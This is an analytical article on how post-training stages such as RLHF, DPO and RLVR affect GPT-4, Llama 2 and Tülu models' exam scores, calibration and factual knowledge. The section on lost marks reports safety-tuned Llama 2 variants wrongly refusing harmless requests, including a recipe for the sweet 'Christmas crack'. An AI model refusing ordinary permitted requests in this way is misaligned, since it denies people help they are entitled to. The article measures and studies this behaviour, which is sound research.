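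OpenAI's average also gives every section the same weight, so AMC 12, with 25 questions, counts as much as the Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program (MKSAP), a set of 1,080 questions for doctors. Counting every question equally reverses the result and puts the base model slightly ahead. It got 2,604 of 3,338 questions right, or 78.0%, and the RLHF model got 2,597, or 77.8%.

MKSAP accounts for almost a third of those questions. The RLHF model got 34 fewer of them right than the base model, scoring 74.7% instead of 77.9%. It got 23 more right on the three sommelier papers. On the other 24 sections together, the base model got 959 of 1,279 questions right and the RLHF model got 963. The MKSAP loss is small but deserves more attention than the swing in AP Microeconomics, because chance has less influence on the score in a long exam. By the formula above, chance would typically move the MKSAP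 difference by about 1.8 points, and the actual difference was 3.1. A proper test would count the questions that only one of the two models got right, but OpenAI published only totals.

### TruthfulQA improved

RLHF did improve GPT-4's results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. OpenAI found that the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but the RLHF model was much better. InstructGPT had also improved on this test, and Meta reported a gain for Llama 2 after its own tuning.

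OpenAI's version of the test was multiple choice, so the gain could not have been overstated by other language models grading written answers, as InstructGPT's was. One question asks whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, and GPT-4 chose the statement that you can over the proverb that you can't.

This seems to conflict with the exam results, since both tests ask the model to pick an option. The wrong answers probably explain the difference. In TruthfulQA, they are false statements that people often write, so a model trained to predict text has learned that they are likely. People don't often repeat a particular wrong value for a reaction's energy, so a general preference for true statements over familiar ones does little to help the model find the right value in a chemistry exam.

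On that reading, RLHF need not have taught GPT-4 anything new about dogs. The base model may have learned both the proverb and the fact, and RLHF may have changed which one it gives. That would still count as elicitation, even though it would be a large gain for users. The RLHF data may also have included TruthfulQA questions or similar ones, which OpenAI says it did not check. Even after RLHF, GPT-4 chose Presley instead of Perkins when asked for the surname of an Elvis who was the son of an actor.

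### Calibration got worse

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% should be correct. OpenAI tested this on part of MMLU, using the probabilities that each model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. It grouped the options by probability and checked what share of each group was correct. The base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the post-trained model was significantly less well calibrated.

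Calibration can fall while accuracy stays the same, because accuracy depends only on which option the model gives the highest probability. Suppose a base model gives four options probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 on each of 100 questions. If its top choice is right on 60 of them, it is perfectly calibrated on those choices. Now suppose training squares each probability and rescales the four to add up to 1, giving about 0.86, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.02. The model still picks the same answers and gets 60 right, but its confidence in them is now 86%. A hospital that had a doctor check only the low-confidence answers would now miss more mistakes.

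In this example, the model has lost no information about the questions, because taking the square root of each new probability and rescaling recovers the original four numbers. An engineer can fit such a correction on questions with known answers if the distortion is fairly uniform. OpenAI did not report whether this would repair GPT-4's calibration. It also did not report the post-trained model's accuracy on the MMLU questions it used, so the evidence that accuracy held steady comes from the exams.

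Pretraining and reward training treat confidence very differently. Suppose a model cannot tell a group of two-option questions apart, and A is the right answer to 60% of them. If the model gives A a probability of q, its average loss under next-token prediction is

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

The average loss is lowest, at 0.67, when q is 0.6. At q = 0.9 it rises to 0.98, because the loss is large in the 40% of cases in which B is right. Pretraining therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards the true frequencies.

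If training instead gives one point for the right letter and nothing for the wrong one, the average reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is highest when q is 1, meaning the model always answers A. The KL penalty restrains this, but often weakly. The exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. The average rewards for A and B differ by 0.2, so at β = 0.02, the value OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the odds in favor of A grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's value, and most chat prompts are not exam questions, so this example shows the direction of the effect but not its size. A reward can therefore damage calibration even when it perfectly tracks correctness. A preference reward may leave the chosen letter unchanged, depending on what raters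 compare.

Later experiments linked the loss of calibration more to supervised fine-tuning than to RLHF. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on instructions with example answers, damaged calibration significantly. The damage grew with longer training and was worse with machine-written examples that covered the range of tasks poorly. It was smaller when training updated only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA. RLHF made little further difference, even after three passes through the data.

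That result doesn't fit easily with the idea that reward training makes a model overconfident. The starting model may have had little calibration left to lose, because it had already been through three rounds of training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers. There may also have been too little reward training to matter. Either way, GPT-4's loss of calibration may have come from SFT, from RLHF or from both. OpenAI attributes it to "post-training", which is a safer claim than the common summary that RLHF ruins calibration.

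*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) nevertheless still repeats that summary. It states that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves, but it cites OpenAI's GPT-4 report for this, so it is not independent confirmation. The paper also suggests the chat format as a possible cause. Instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own earlier output than when it is presented as a user's. Part of a measured calibration loss could therefore depend on how the evaluator formats the conversation.

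The same paper discusses how most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so guessing among four options scores a quarter of a mark more on average than abstaining. Developers who choose training methods by such scores have no reason to preserve calibration. For example, GPT-4's average exam score hardly changed after RLHF, although the model's confidence became less reliable.

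Researchers have also tried to fix the reward model. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) studies the confidence a model states in its answer, rather than the letter probabilities that OpenAI measured. It compares how reward models score the same answer with a high and a low confidence rating attached. After the paper's calibration training, reward models built on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B gave an answer that raters had rejected a higher score with the low rating than with the high one. A language model trained with such a reward model should get less reward for sounding sure of a bad answer.

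Post-training made GPT-4 less well calibrated than its base model, but the finished model was not poorly calibrated by the standards of its time. On medical questions, Nori and colleagues found it significantly better calibrated than GPT-3.5.

### Limits of the comparison

The 28 sections contain no written answers. Many of the exams also have essays or worked problems, which OpenAI gave to the RLHF model as plain instructions. It did not compare the two models on these questions because its method probably favored a model that follows instructions. That reason is sound, but the comparison therefore omits the part of the exams where post-training might matter most. Essay graders judge structure and tone as well as knowledge, and a base model might write a worse essay from the same knowledge or stray from the question.

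OpenAI searched the pretraining data for exam questions by looking for matching strings of 50 characters. It found 39% of the questions on the law school admission test and 82% of the multiple-choice questions on AP English Literature. This should not bias the comparison much, since both models had the same pretraining. Exam questions in the post-training data would be a bigger problem, because only the RLHF model would have seen them, and the marks it gained from them could hide a real loss elsewhere. OpenAI thought the post-training data was unlikely to contain exam questions because it was vastly smaller, but did not check.

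Both models were given a suitable prompt format, but not necessarily their best prompts, so the choice of prompts could favor one of them. OpenAI tuned its method on practice exams before the final runs but did not say which model it used. If it used the RLHF model, the settings may suit that model better, and tuning them separately for the base model might have raised the base model's score.

In this comparison, "RLHF" covers several kinds of training. OpenAI used extra SFT data for safety, and part of the reward came from GPT-4 itself, which used a written rubric to classify replies, for example as refusals in the desired style. Training rewarded the replies that met the rubric. OpenAI published no scores from the stages between the base model and the finished one, so the exam averages can't show the effect of each stage. If SFT lowered the average by 3 points and reward training raised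 it by 3, the final average would be the same as if neither stage had changed anything.

The result also concerns one 2023 model, whose size, data and training method OpenAI kept secret. Its base model was already strong, and its pretraining data included mathematics training problems, so post-training had less ability left to elicit than it might in a weaker model. A different post-training method, especially one with a large RLVR stage, could change exam scores far more.

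## Llama 2: what Meta measured and what others measured later

When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it used almost entirely different tests for its base models and its chat models, whereas OpenAI had given GPT-4 the same exams before and after RLHF. Meta ran the base models on academic benchmarks. For the chat models, Llama 2-Chat, it reported which answers people and other models preferred, along with scores for truthfulness and toxicity. Meta makes strong claims for RLHF in its paper, but outside researchers produced most of the chat models' academic scores.

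### Separate tests for the base and chat models

The largest base model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 68.9% on MMLU with five solved examples in the prompt and 56.8% on GSM8K with eight. Touvron and colleagues also searched the pretraining data for test questions and found that overlap had a small effect on MMLU, where the model scored 68.0% on questions with little or no overlap. As with GPT-4, this overlap should matter little when comparing the base and chat models.

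Meta published no MMLU or GSM8K score for Llama 2-Chat. The closest result is from an experiment that gave the chat model a calculator and tested it on three sets of mathematics word problems. It scored 67.1% on ASDiv, 69.2% on SVAMP and 82.4% on MAWPS. Toolformer, an earlier system trained specifically to call tools, had scored 40.4%, 29.4% and 44.0% on the same sets. Meta's training data contained no labelled examples of tool use, and Touvron and colleagues conclude that tool use "can spontaneously emerge from alignment". They give no scores for the Llama 2 base model with the same calculator, so the experiment can't show how much of this ability came from alignment.

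TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, is the closest Meta came to a before-and-after comparison. Meta put six sample questions with answers in the prompt and used a fine-tuned GPT-3 to classify whether each reply was true and whether it was informative. The table shows the percentage of replies that were both.

| Parameters | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 33.29 | 57.04 |
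| 13B | 41.86 | 62.18 |
| 34B | 43.45 | 67.20 |
| 70B | 50.18 | 64.14 |

The 70B model's share of true replies rose from 53.4% before tuning to 67.1% after, while its share of informative replies hardly changed (96.2% before and 97.1% after). The gain therefore did not come from declining to answer, which is another way to avoid false statements. The size of the gain is less certain, because automatic grades had overstated InstructGPT's improvement on the same test.

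The 7B chat model scored above the 70B base model. It may have learned some of this from the 70B chat model. Meta trained five successive RLHF versions, and until the fourth it used only rejection sampling, in which the model generates several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developers fine-tune the model on the best one. Only the 70B chat model generated answers, and Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on the selected ones, so they were learning from a stronger model as well as from raters' preferences. Touvron and colleagues left analyzing the effect of this for future work. The 70B model had no larger model to learn from, and it gained 14 points, while the others gained 20 to 24.

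Toxicity fell much further. On ToxiGen, whose prompts mention minority groups, a classifier judged 24.60% of the 70B base model's outputs toxic and 0.01% of the chat model's. In another test, the models continued the opening words of Wikipedia articles, and a program scored the sentiment of the result from −1 to 1. The 70B chat model was more positive than the base model about very different subjects. Scores rose from 0.20 to 0.47 for railway occupations, from 0.30 to 0.57 for capitalism, from 0.17 to 0.28 for communism and from −0.10 to −0.01 for fascism. A shift this broad looks like a change of tone, which is weak evidence of any change in what the model knows.

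### Raters found it about even with ChatGPT

For its main human evaluation, Meta collected about 4,000 prompts, including single questions and longer conversations. Three raters compared each pair of answers side by side and rated which was better on a seven-point scale, considering helpfulness, safety and honesty. Llama 2-Chat 70B won 36% of its comparisons with the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Raters agreed only moderately, and least when two models were closely matched, as these were.

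The prompts covered factual questions, writing, help with language, recommendations and dialogue. Touvron and colleagues note that the set had no coding or reasoning prompts, although one of their printed examples is a request to explain how removing 35% of 60 jelly beans leaves 39. Llama 2-Chat did better than ChatGPT on the factual questions. Its answers were not necessarily more accurate, because in some cases both models answered correctly and the raters preferred Llama's style.

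The result also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. In the main comparison, ChatGPT received the prompt Meta had written for its own model, which asks for helpful, safe and honest answers. When Meta repeated the evaluation without a system prompt for ChatGPT, Llama's win rate rose from 36% to 44% overall, and to nearly 49% on single questions. The overall increase was larger than the original gap between wins and losses, although neither model's weights had changed.

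Meta also used GPT-4 as a judge, and the latest Llama 2-Chat won more than 60% of those comparisons, excluding ties. Leaving ties out of the human result too gives Llama a 53% win rate. The two evaluations used different prompts, so the gap doesn't directly measure GPT-4's bias, but the human result was clearly closer to an even split.

Academic tests show a much larger gap between these two models. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested Llama 2-Chat and the same March 2023 version of ChatGPT while evaluating their own Tülu 2 models. They used BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to open-ended requests with another model's. The AlpacaEval score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins.

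| Test | ChatGPT, March 2023 | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Llama 2-Chat 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.9 | 60.9 | 46.8 |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 59.0 | 12.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 66.1 | 49.0 | 25.6 |
| HumanEval (pass@10) | 88.4 | 52.1 | 24.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 83.6 | 94.5 | 87.3 |

ChatGPT led the 70B model by 17 points on school mathematics and by 36 on writing code, which Meta's human evaluation left out. GPT-4 preferred the 7B model's answers more often than it preferred ChatGPT's, although the 7B model solved fewer than one in six of the GSM8K problems that ChatGPT could solve. A developer who looked only at preference results would have wrongly ranked the 7B model above ChatGPT for mathematics.

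### Meta's argument that RLHF improves writing

Besides claiming that people liked the answers, Touvron and colleagues argue that RLHF drives the "superior writing abilities" of language models. The annotators who write SFT examples vary in skill, so the model learns from weak answers as well as good ones, and none of its SFT examples are better than the best annotator's work.

Comparing two answers is easier than writing one, and Touvron and colleagues argue that people also do it more consistently. The reward model soon learns to give poor answers low scores, and RLHF makes such answers rarer. If the language model writes a good answer that no annotator could have written, a rater can still recognize its quality. Touvron and colleagues compare this to art, which people can appreciate and criticize without being accomplished artists.

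In a commentary published the week Llama 2 was released, Lambert called the Llama 2 paper the first to claim that RLHF raises a model's ceiling. Other groups had presented RLHF as important, but mostly as a tool for style or safety. Lambert himself described a more modest effect on Llama 2. He wrote that the base model's capability is "what everything else relies on", and that RLHF makes the model easier to use and makes its knowledge available.

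Meta has fairly good evidence that RLHF removed bad answers. From the SFT versions to the later RLHF versions, the lowest-scoring answers gradually disappeared. The scores came from Meta's own reward models, which the training optimized for, so they would probably have risen even if readers saw no improvement. But GPT-4, which wasn't used in the training, also rated the later versions higher. Meta checked the scores against another reward model, trained on public data, and saw no sign that they were drifting away from human preferences.

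The claim about exceeding human writers has much less evidence. Meta's direct comparison with annotators covered 180 examples and used the SFT model, so it showed only that the model had roughly reached the annotators' level before RLHF began. Touvron and colleagues did not publish a similar comparison for the final model. They cite other researchers' work for the claim that language models now surpass annotators at some tasks.

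Rejection sampling also shows how RLHF could improve a model's typical answer without improving its best one. Meta drew up to 100 answers to each prompt and compared the highest reward with the median. The highest reward kept rising as the number of samples grew, while the median stayed flat. Touvron and colleagues read the gap as the possible gain from training on the best answer. Because the model had already written that answer, training on it could make excellent replies common without adding any ability in the strictest sense. For example, a model that writes an excellent reply once in 50 attempts will write at least one in 87% of batches of 100.

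Repeated rounds could achieve more than a single round, because the second round samples from an improved model, whose best replies may be ones that the first model would almost never have written. Meta's reward curves can't show whether this happened. To find out, Meta would have had to draw a very large number of answers from the SFT model and have people compare the best of them with the final model's.

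### What RLHF changed along the way

The third RLHF version of Llama 2 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. Meta had trained it only on answers sampled from the second version. In later rounds, Meta added the best answers from all previous versions, and Touvron and colleagues report that this fixed the problem. They noticed the decline by reading outputs and give no figures for it or for the recovery.

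The likely cause is the choice of training answers. Touvron and colleagues indicate that each RLHF version started again from the base model, so the third version would not have inherited damaged weights from the second. It probably saw too few good rhymes in training. If the reward model gave little weight to rhyme, it would sometimes score a warm, fluent poem that didn't rhyme above one that did, and the next version would learn from that choice. Adding older answers is much like mixing pretraining text into InstructGPT's training, as OpenAI did, since both put back examples of something the model used to do. The episode is good evidence that preference training can weaken a skill nobody meant to change, although the base model may have been able to rhyme all along.

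Early RLHF versions also stopped following standing instructions, such as to act as a certain public figure, after a few exchanges. In a human evaluation, the model could refer to its assigned hobby or persona 100% of the time at the second turn, 10% at the fourth and 0% at the sixth. To fix this, Meta used a method called Ghost Attention. It added the instruction to every user message and sampled the model's replies, then deleted the instruction from all messages except the first and fine-tuned the model on those replies. Afterwards the model scored 100% through turn 20. This is a plain case of elicitation, because the model could already stay in role if the user kept repeating the instruction, and training removed the need to repeat it.

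RLHF also narrowed the range of answers to factual questions. Meta gave each model ten factual and ten creative prompts, sampled 25 replies to each at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5, and measured how much the replies overlapped. After RLHF, higher temperatures still made replies to creative prompts more varied, but for factual prompts the model increasingly repeated the same reply.

Touvron and colleagues did not report whether the repeated replies were correct. Suppose a model names the right capital of one country in 70% of its samples, and the right capital of another in 40%, with a single wrong city making up the other 60%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 100% on the first question and falls to zero on the second. An evaluator who took only the most probable answer before and after training would see no change on either question. An apparent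 gain or loss of knowledge in sampled answers can therefore come partly from a change in how often the model gives its most probable answer.

### Academic scores for the chat models

Ivison and colleagues report scores for three sizes of Llama 2-Chat on tests that Meta had run only on the base models. The table compares the two groups' results.

| Test | Parameters | Base model (Meta) | Chat model (Ivison and colleagues) |
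|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7B | 45.3 | 46.8 |
| | 13B | 54.8 | 53.2 |
| | 70B | 68.9 | 60.9 |
| GSM8K | 7B | 14.6 | 12.0 |
| | 13B | 28.7 | 9.0 |
| | 70B | 56.8 | 59.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 7B | 32.6 | 25.6 |
| | 13B | 39.4 | 40.3 |
| | 70B | 51.2 | 49.0 |

On MMLU, the two smaller chat models scored close to their base models, and the 70B chat model scored 8 points lower than its base. On GSM8K, the 70B chat model scored about the same as its base, but the 13B chat model scored two-thirds lower. If tuning had reduced ability in general, the losses should not have been mainly in knowledge at one size and in arithmetic at another.

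Chance explains some of the differences. Every GSM8K score in Ivison and colleagues' main table is a multiple of half a point, which suggests that they used 200 questions. If so, the standard error on the 70B model's 59.0% is about 3.5 points, so its 2.2-point lead over the base model means little. The 7B model's lead over the 13B model would amount to six questions. But the fall from 28.7% to 9.0% is far too large to be due to chance.

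Both groups put eight solved problems in the GSM8K prompt, but their MMLU prompts differed. Meta gave the base models five examples, and Ivison and colleagues gave the chat models none. Examples had raised GPT-3's score by about 6 points, so their absence could explain much of the 70B chat model's 8-point deficit. But Tülu 2 70B, which starts from the same base model, scored 67.3% without examples in the same evaluation, which suggests that the missing examples don't explain all of it.

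That comparison shows that Llama 2 70B can be tuned to score almost as well without examples in the prompt as the base model did with them. It doesn't show that Meta's tuning erased the knowledge behind the other 6 points. The Tülu 2 training data included 50,000 of FLAN's benchmark-style examples, while Meta had set aside millions of examples from other organizations' datasets because a smaller number of its own gave better dialogue. Tülu 2 may have scored higher than Meta's tuned model simply because it was trained on more benchmark-style questions.

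A cleaner test would run each Llama 2 base model and its chat version through the same evaluation code. Ivison and colleagues' table doesn't allow this comparison because it has no rows for the untuned models. Two groups can get very different results for the same system. On ToxiGen, Meta found toxic output from ChatGPT in 0.20% of cases, while Ivison and colleagues found it in 27.7% for the March 2023 version and 0.5% for the June version.

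### How a chat model can lose marks without losing knowledge

Developers train a chat model on conversations laid out in a chat template, with markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. If an evaluator leaves the template out, the model gets a kind of text it rarely or never saw in post-training. It may continue the exam paper as a base model would, or it may do so badly. If the evaluator uses the template, the model treats the exam question as a user's message and may reply with a full sentence when the scoring program expects a letter.

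Log-likelihood scoring always produces a letter, but it may not be the one the model would have given in a sentence. Suppose a chat model would answer a question with "The correct answer is B". At the start of its reply, it gives "The" a probability of 95% and each of the four letters less than 1%. If A gets 0.8% and B gets 0.6%, the evaluator records A and marks the answer wrong. B might have had 90% if the evaluator had compared the letters after the words "The correct answer is". Few replies in a chat model's training data begin with a bare letter, so training does little to keep those small first-token probabilities in the right order.

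A scoring program can mark a correct generated answer wrong because it reads the wrong part of the reply. Many programs take the last number in a reply as the answer to a mathematics problem. If a model correctly answers 11 to the tennis ball problem and then offers "2 more practice problems", the program records 2. This kind of error might explain why the 13B chat model scored below the 7B on GSM8K even though GPT-4 preferred its conversational answers 91.4% of the time on AlpacaEval. Confirming this would require reading the replies.

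Refusals can also lower a model's score. Touvron and colleagues trained six model variants on increasing amounts of safety data and counted how often each one wrongly refused a harmless request. The variant trained on all the safety data refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but 27% of a set of 210 harmless prompts chosen because they looked dangerous. One variant treated Christmas crack, a sweet, as a drug and refused to give a recipe for it.

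These rates put rough limits on how much refusals could have lowered the 70B model's MMLU score. If a model would have answered 68.9% of the questions correctly but refuses a random share f of them, its score falls by 68.9 × f points. A refusal rate of 0.05% would lower the score by about 0.03 points, and a rate of 27% would lower it by almost 19. An 8-point loss would need a rate of about 12%. Most exam questions don't mention anything that sounds dangerous, so refusals are unlikely to account for the whole difference.

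A refusal can also hide that the model had no correct answer. One test prompt asked what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like, and neither variant identified the dessert. The variant trained with no safety data described a spicy Thai dish of meat or fish, and the one trained with all the safety data warned against sexual activities with a pan.

Preference tuning may also make a fact harder to retrieve even though it remains in the model's weights. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) trained a model on text about a small set of documents and then tried to improve its answers with DPO. In each preference pair, the chosen answer was a correct reference answer and the rejected one was the model's own. About two-thirds of the model's answers matched the reference on the facts and differed only in features such as length and wording.

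Ordinary DPO made all of those answers less likely, including the correct ones, and accuracy did not improve. The researchers then reversed the preference in pairs where the model had been factually correct, and weighted these pairs so that the pressure toward one style cancelled out on average. With these changes, accuracy rose. Both runs began from the same model and used the same reference answers, so the difference came from how preference tuning affected knowledge the model already had. Meta's raters judged real conversations rather than pairs of this kind, so the experiment shows only that the problem can arise.

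Yamamoto and Kawahara also give a reason to expect that preference tuning will mostly preserve stored knowledge. The KL penalty is zero when training starts, so any later model that does better on the RLHF objective must have gained at least as much reward as it pays in penalty:

KL( π ‖ π_ref ) ≤ (gain in average reward) / β

A large β therefore keeps the tuned model close to where it started. Meta's β for the 70B model was only 0.005. Meta also rescaled rewards before training so that one unit was roughly one standard deviation. If the average reward rose by 2 units, the formula would allow a divergence of up to 400. The average answer in Meta's comparison data was 234 tokens long. Over an answer of that length, a divergence of 400 would let the tuned model make each token about 5.5 times as probable as the reference model did. Meta ran PPO for only 200 to 400 steps, and the real change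 may have been far smaller, but the limit is too loose to guarantee that Llama 2-Chat kept all of its base model's knowledge.

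## Tülu and OLMo: scores after each training stage

The Allen Institute for AI releases separate versions of its models after SFT and after preference tuning, two stages that most before-and-after comparisons combine. The preference-tuned model starts from the SFT model's weights, and the same evaluation code scores both, so any difference beyond noise comes from preference tuning.

The institute makes Tülu by post-training another company's base model, while for OLMo it does the pretraining too. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) lists separate checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR at three sizes, along with the training data and code, so outsiders can score any stage again with their own prompts or repeat the training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) repeated SFT, DPO and RLVR for OLMo 2, using the institute's published scripts and nearly identical settings.

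The Tülu and OLMo releases are the best published evidence on what each training stage does. They are better evidence about preference tuning in general than about human feedback, because their preference stages use DPO rather than RLHF and language models wrote and ranked most of the answers. Separate experiments with Tülu 2 cover human preferences and PPO.

### Tülu 2: chat ratings rose and most test scores did not

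Tülu 2, from 2023, starts from Llama 2. It was trained with SFT on about 326,000 examples, then with DPO on UltraFeedback, a collection in which a language model rated other models' answers on qualities such as helpfulness. Ivison and colleagues tested the models after each stage and tested the untuned Llama 2 models on most of the same tasks. Each cell below gives the scores before tuning, after SFT and after DPO.

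| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 41.8 → 50.4 → 50.7 | 52.0 → 55.4 → 55.3 | 64.5 → 67.3 → 67.8 |
| GSM8K | 12.0 → 34.0 → 34.5 | 25.0 → 46.0 → 49.5 | 55.5 → 73.0 → 71.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39.3 → 48.5 → 45.5 | 48.9 → 49.5 → 49.4 | 66.0 → 68.4 → 66.0 |
| TydiQA (questions about passages in several languages) | 51.2 → 46.4 → 44.5 | 56.5 → 53.2 → 39.7 | 62.6 → 53.6 → 35.8 |
| HumanEval (pass@10) | 26.8 → 36.9 → 40.0 | 32.5 → 49.0 → 48.9 | 60.1 → 68.5 → 68.9 |
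| AlpacaEval (no base score) | 73.9 → 85.1 | 78.9 → 89.5 | 86.6 → 95.1 |

SFT produced nearly all of the gains over the base model. Averaged across the three model sizes, it accounted for 20.2 of the 21.0 points gained on GSM8K, 4.9 of the 5.2 on MMLU and 11.7 of the 12.8 on HumanEval. Part of the GSM8K gain probably came from training on very similar problems, since the SFT data included examples from GSM8K's training set.

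DPO raised AlpacaEval scores by 8 to 11 points at every model size and changed most other scores little. On BIG-Bench Hard, it erased the 70B model's gain from SFT. Ivison and colleagues conclude that DPO "does not significantly change model capabilities", except for multilingual ability.

TydiQA is a large exception. The 70B model's score fell 9 points in SFT and another 17.8 in DPO. Ivison and colleagues point out that both sets of training data are mostly English. The scoring may also have contributed. TydiQA uses F1, the word-overlap measure that penalized InstructGPT's longer replies, and DPO made the 70B model's AlpacaEval answers about 40% longer. A model that answers in a full sentence would lose marks in English too, so scores for the English questions alone would help to separate the two explanations.

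Results differed even between the tests of chat quality. At 7B, DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 11 points but left the MT-Bench score at 6.3 out of 10. GPT-4 grades both tests.

When tested with the same code and no examples in the prompt, Llama 2-Chat 70B scored 60.9% on MMLU and its base model scored 64.5%, a difference of 3.6 points. More than half of the chat model's apparent 8-point loss therefore came from comparing scores measured by two different groups.

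### Changing the preferences, the algorithm and the reward model

The Tülu 2 paper tested one algorithm on one preference dataset. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) started with the 13B SFT model and varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used in PPO training. It scored the resulting models on 11 tests grouped by skill.

"Unpacking DPO and PPO" ran DPO separately on 14 preference datasets, counting UltraFeedback twice because it was scored in two ways. Six datasets came from human annotators, two from votes on websites and the rest from language models. MMLU scores hardly changed with any of them. The SFT model scored 55.4%, and the 14 tuned models scored between 54.7% and 55.7%. This is strong evidence that the common sources of preference data, human or not, add little to what a model knows about exam subjects.

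Scores on other skills depended heavily on the source of the preference data. Training on 2024 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers vote between two chatbots' answers, raised the instruction-following score from 44.2 to 50.7 and the reasoning score (an average of GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard) from 47.8 to 50.4. But it lowered the coding score from 45.1 to 37.7 and the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Training on Anthropic's human comparisons raised the TruthfulQA score from 56.6 to 65.6 and lowered reasoning slightly. UltraFeedback gave the best overall results, raising TruthfulQA to 69.3 and instruction following to 52.8.

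PRM800k, one of the human datasets, comes from a project in which people marked the steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong, so it reflects correctness rather than taste. It raised the reasoning score to 49.7, slightly less than the Chatbot Arena votes did, although it had only about 7,000 examples against 34,000. Preferences can therefore improve reasoning scores without correctness labels. Volunteers who vote for clear, worked answers may push the model in much the same direction.

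Scores also depended on the algorithm: across five datasets, models trained with PPO scored an average of 1.3 points higher on reasoning and 2.9 higher on coding than models trained with DPO on the same labelled data, but 2.5 lower on TruthfulQA, with no difference on MMLU. The PPO models were also far more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, even when the prompt contained no worked examples. Ivison and colleagues suggest that this may explain the reasoning gains.

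PPO improved mathematics most when it used a larger reward model. GSM8K accuracy was 46% after SFT, 53% after PPO with a 13B reward model and 58% with a 70B one. It reached 62% when the team also used questions from GSM8K's training set as prompts, which did not require the correct answers. If the test used 200 questions, as the Tülu 2 evaluation apparently did, the 16-point gain over SFT would be 32 more correct answers, about three times the standard error of the difference. PPO with a reward model trained on preferences can improve a mathematics score well beyond what SFT achieved, at least when the training prompts closely resemble the test questions.

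In the best general-purpose recipe, the 70B reward model was trained on UltraFeedback, and the PPO prompts came from the same dataset. Comparing this recipe's scores with those of the base and SFT models shows how much of the change came from each training stage.

| Skill | Base | SFT | PPO | SFT's share of the gain | PPO's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 52.0 | 55.4 | 55.4 | 100% | 0% |
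| Reasoning | 37.0 | 47.8 | 53.9 | 64% | 36% |
| Coding | 30.7 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 87% | 13% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 32.7 | 56.6 | 72.3 | 60% | 40% |

These shares depend on the training recipe. With Llama 3 8B as the base model, the reasoning score was 58.6 after SFT, 56.2 after DPO and 60.8 after PPO with the 70B reward model. When the team added mathematics and coding prompts to the PPO run, the score fell to 40.6. Longer training could also reverse a gain. As PPO continued, GSM8K scores fell while AlpacaEval scores kept rising.

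### Tülu 3 and OLMo 2: larger gains in mathematics

Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 models. To build about 354,000 preference pairs for training, the team had the SFT model and other language models answer the same prompts, then had a language model compare the answers. A model acting as judge can mark an answer down for an error, but it may also reward a confident mistake. Only the last stage, RLVR, checks the answers, and it covers mathematics problems and instructions that a program can verify.

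The table shows scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR. PopQA consists of short factual questions, many of them obscure, and MATH consists of competition problems. HumanEval+ is HumanEval with more tests for each program. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as "your answer should contain exactly 3 paragraphs". AlpacaEval 2 corrects for answer length.

| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
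| MMLU | 65.9 → 68.7 → 68.2 | 78.9 → 83.3 → 83.1 | 84.4 → 86.6 → 87.0 |
| PopQA | 29.3 → 29.3 → 29.1 | 48.6 → 46.3 → 46.5 | 55.7 → 55.4 → 55.5 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 91.1 → 93.5 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 → 95.5 |
| MATH | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
| HumanEval+ (pass@10) | 81.4 → 78.6 → 79.2 | 87.3 → 88.4 → 88.0 | 93.3 → 93.9 → 92.9 |
| IFEval | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 |
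| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 |

DPO did little to improve math scores in Tülu 2, but in Tülu 3 it raised MATH scores by 10.5 points at 8B and 8.6 at 70B. At 405B, DPO lowered the MATH score by 3.5 points, and RLVR then raised it by 7.4. Some coding scores rose and others fell.

Tülu 3's MMLU scores also rose by 2 to 4 points after DPO, while Tülu 2's stayed flat. Tülu 2 had to answer without writing any reasoning, whereas Tülu 3 reasoned first, so better or more consistent reasoning could have raised Tülu 3's scores without any new knowledge. The PopQA scores support this explanation, since they stayed the same or fell slightly after DPO, and reasoning is little help in recalling obscure facts.

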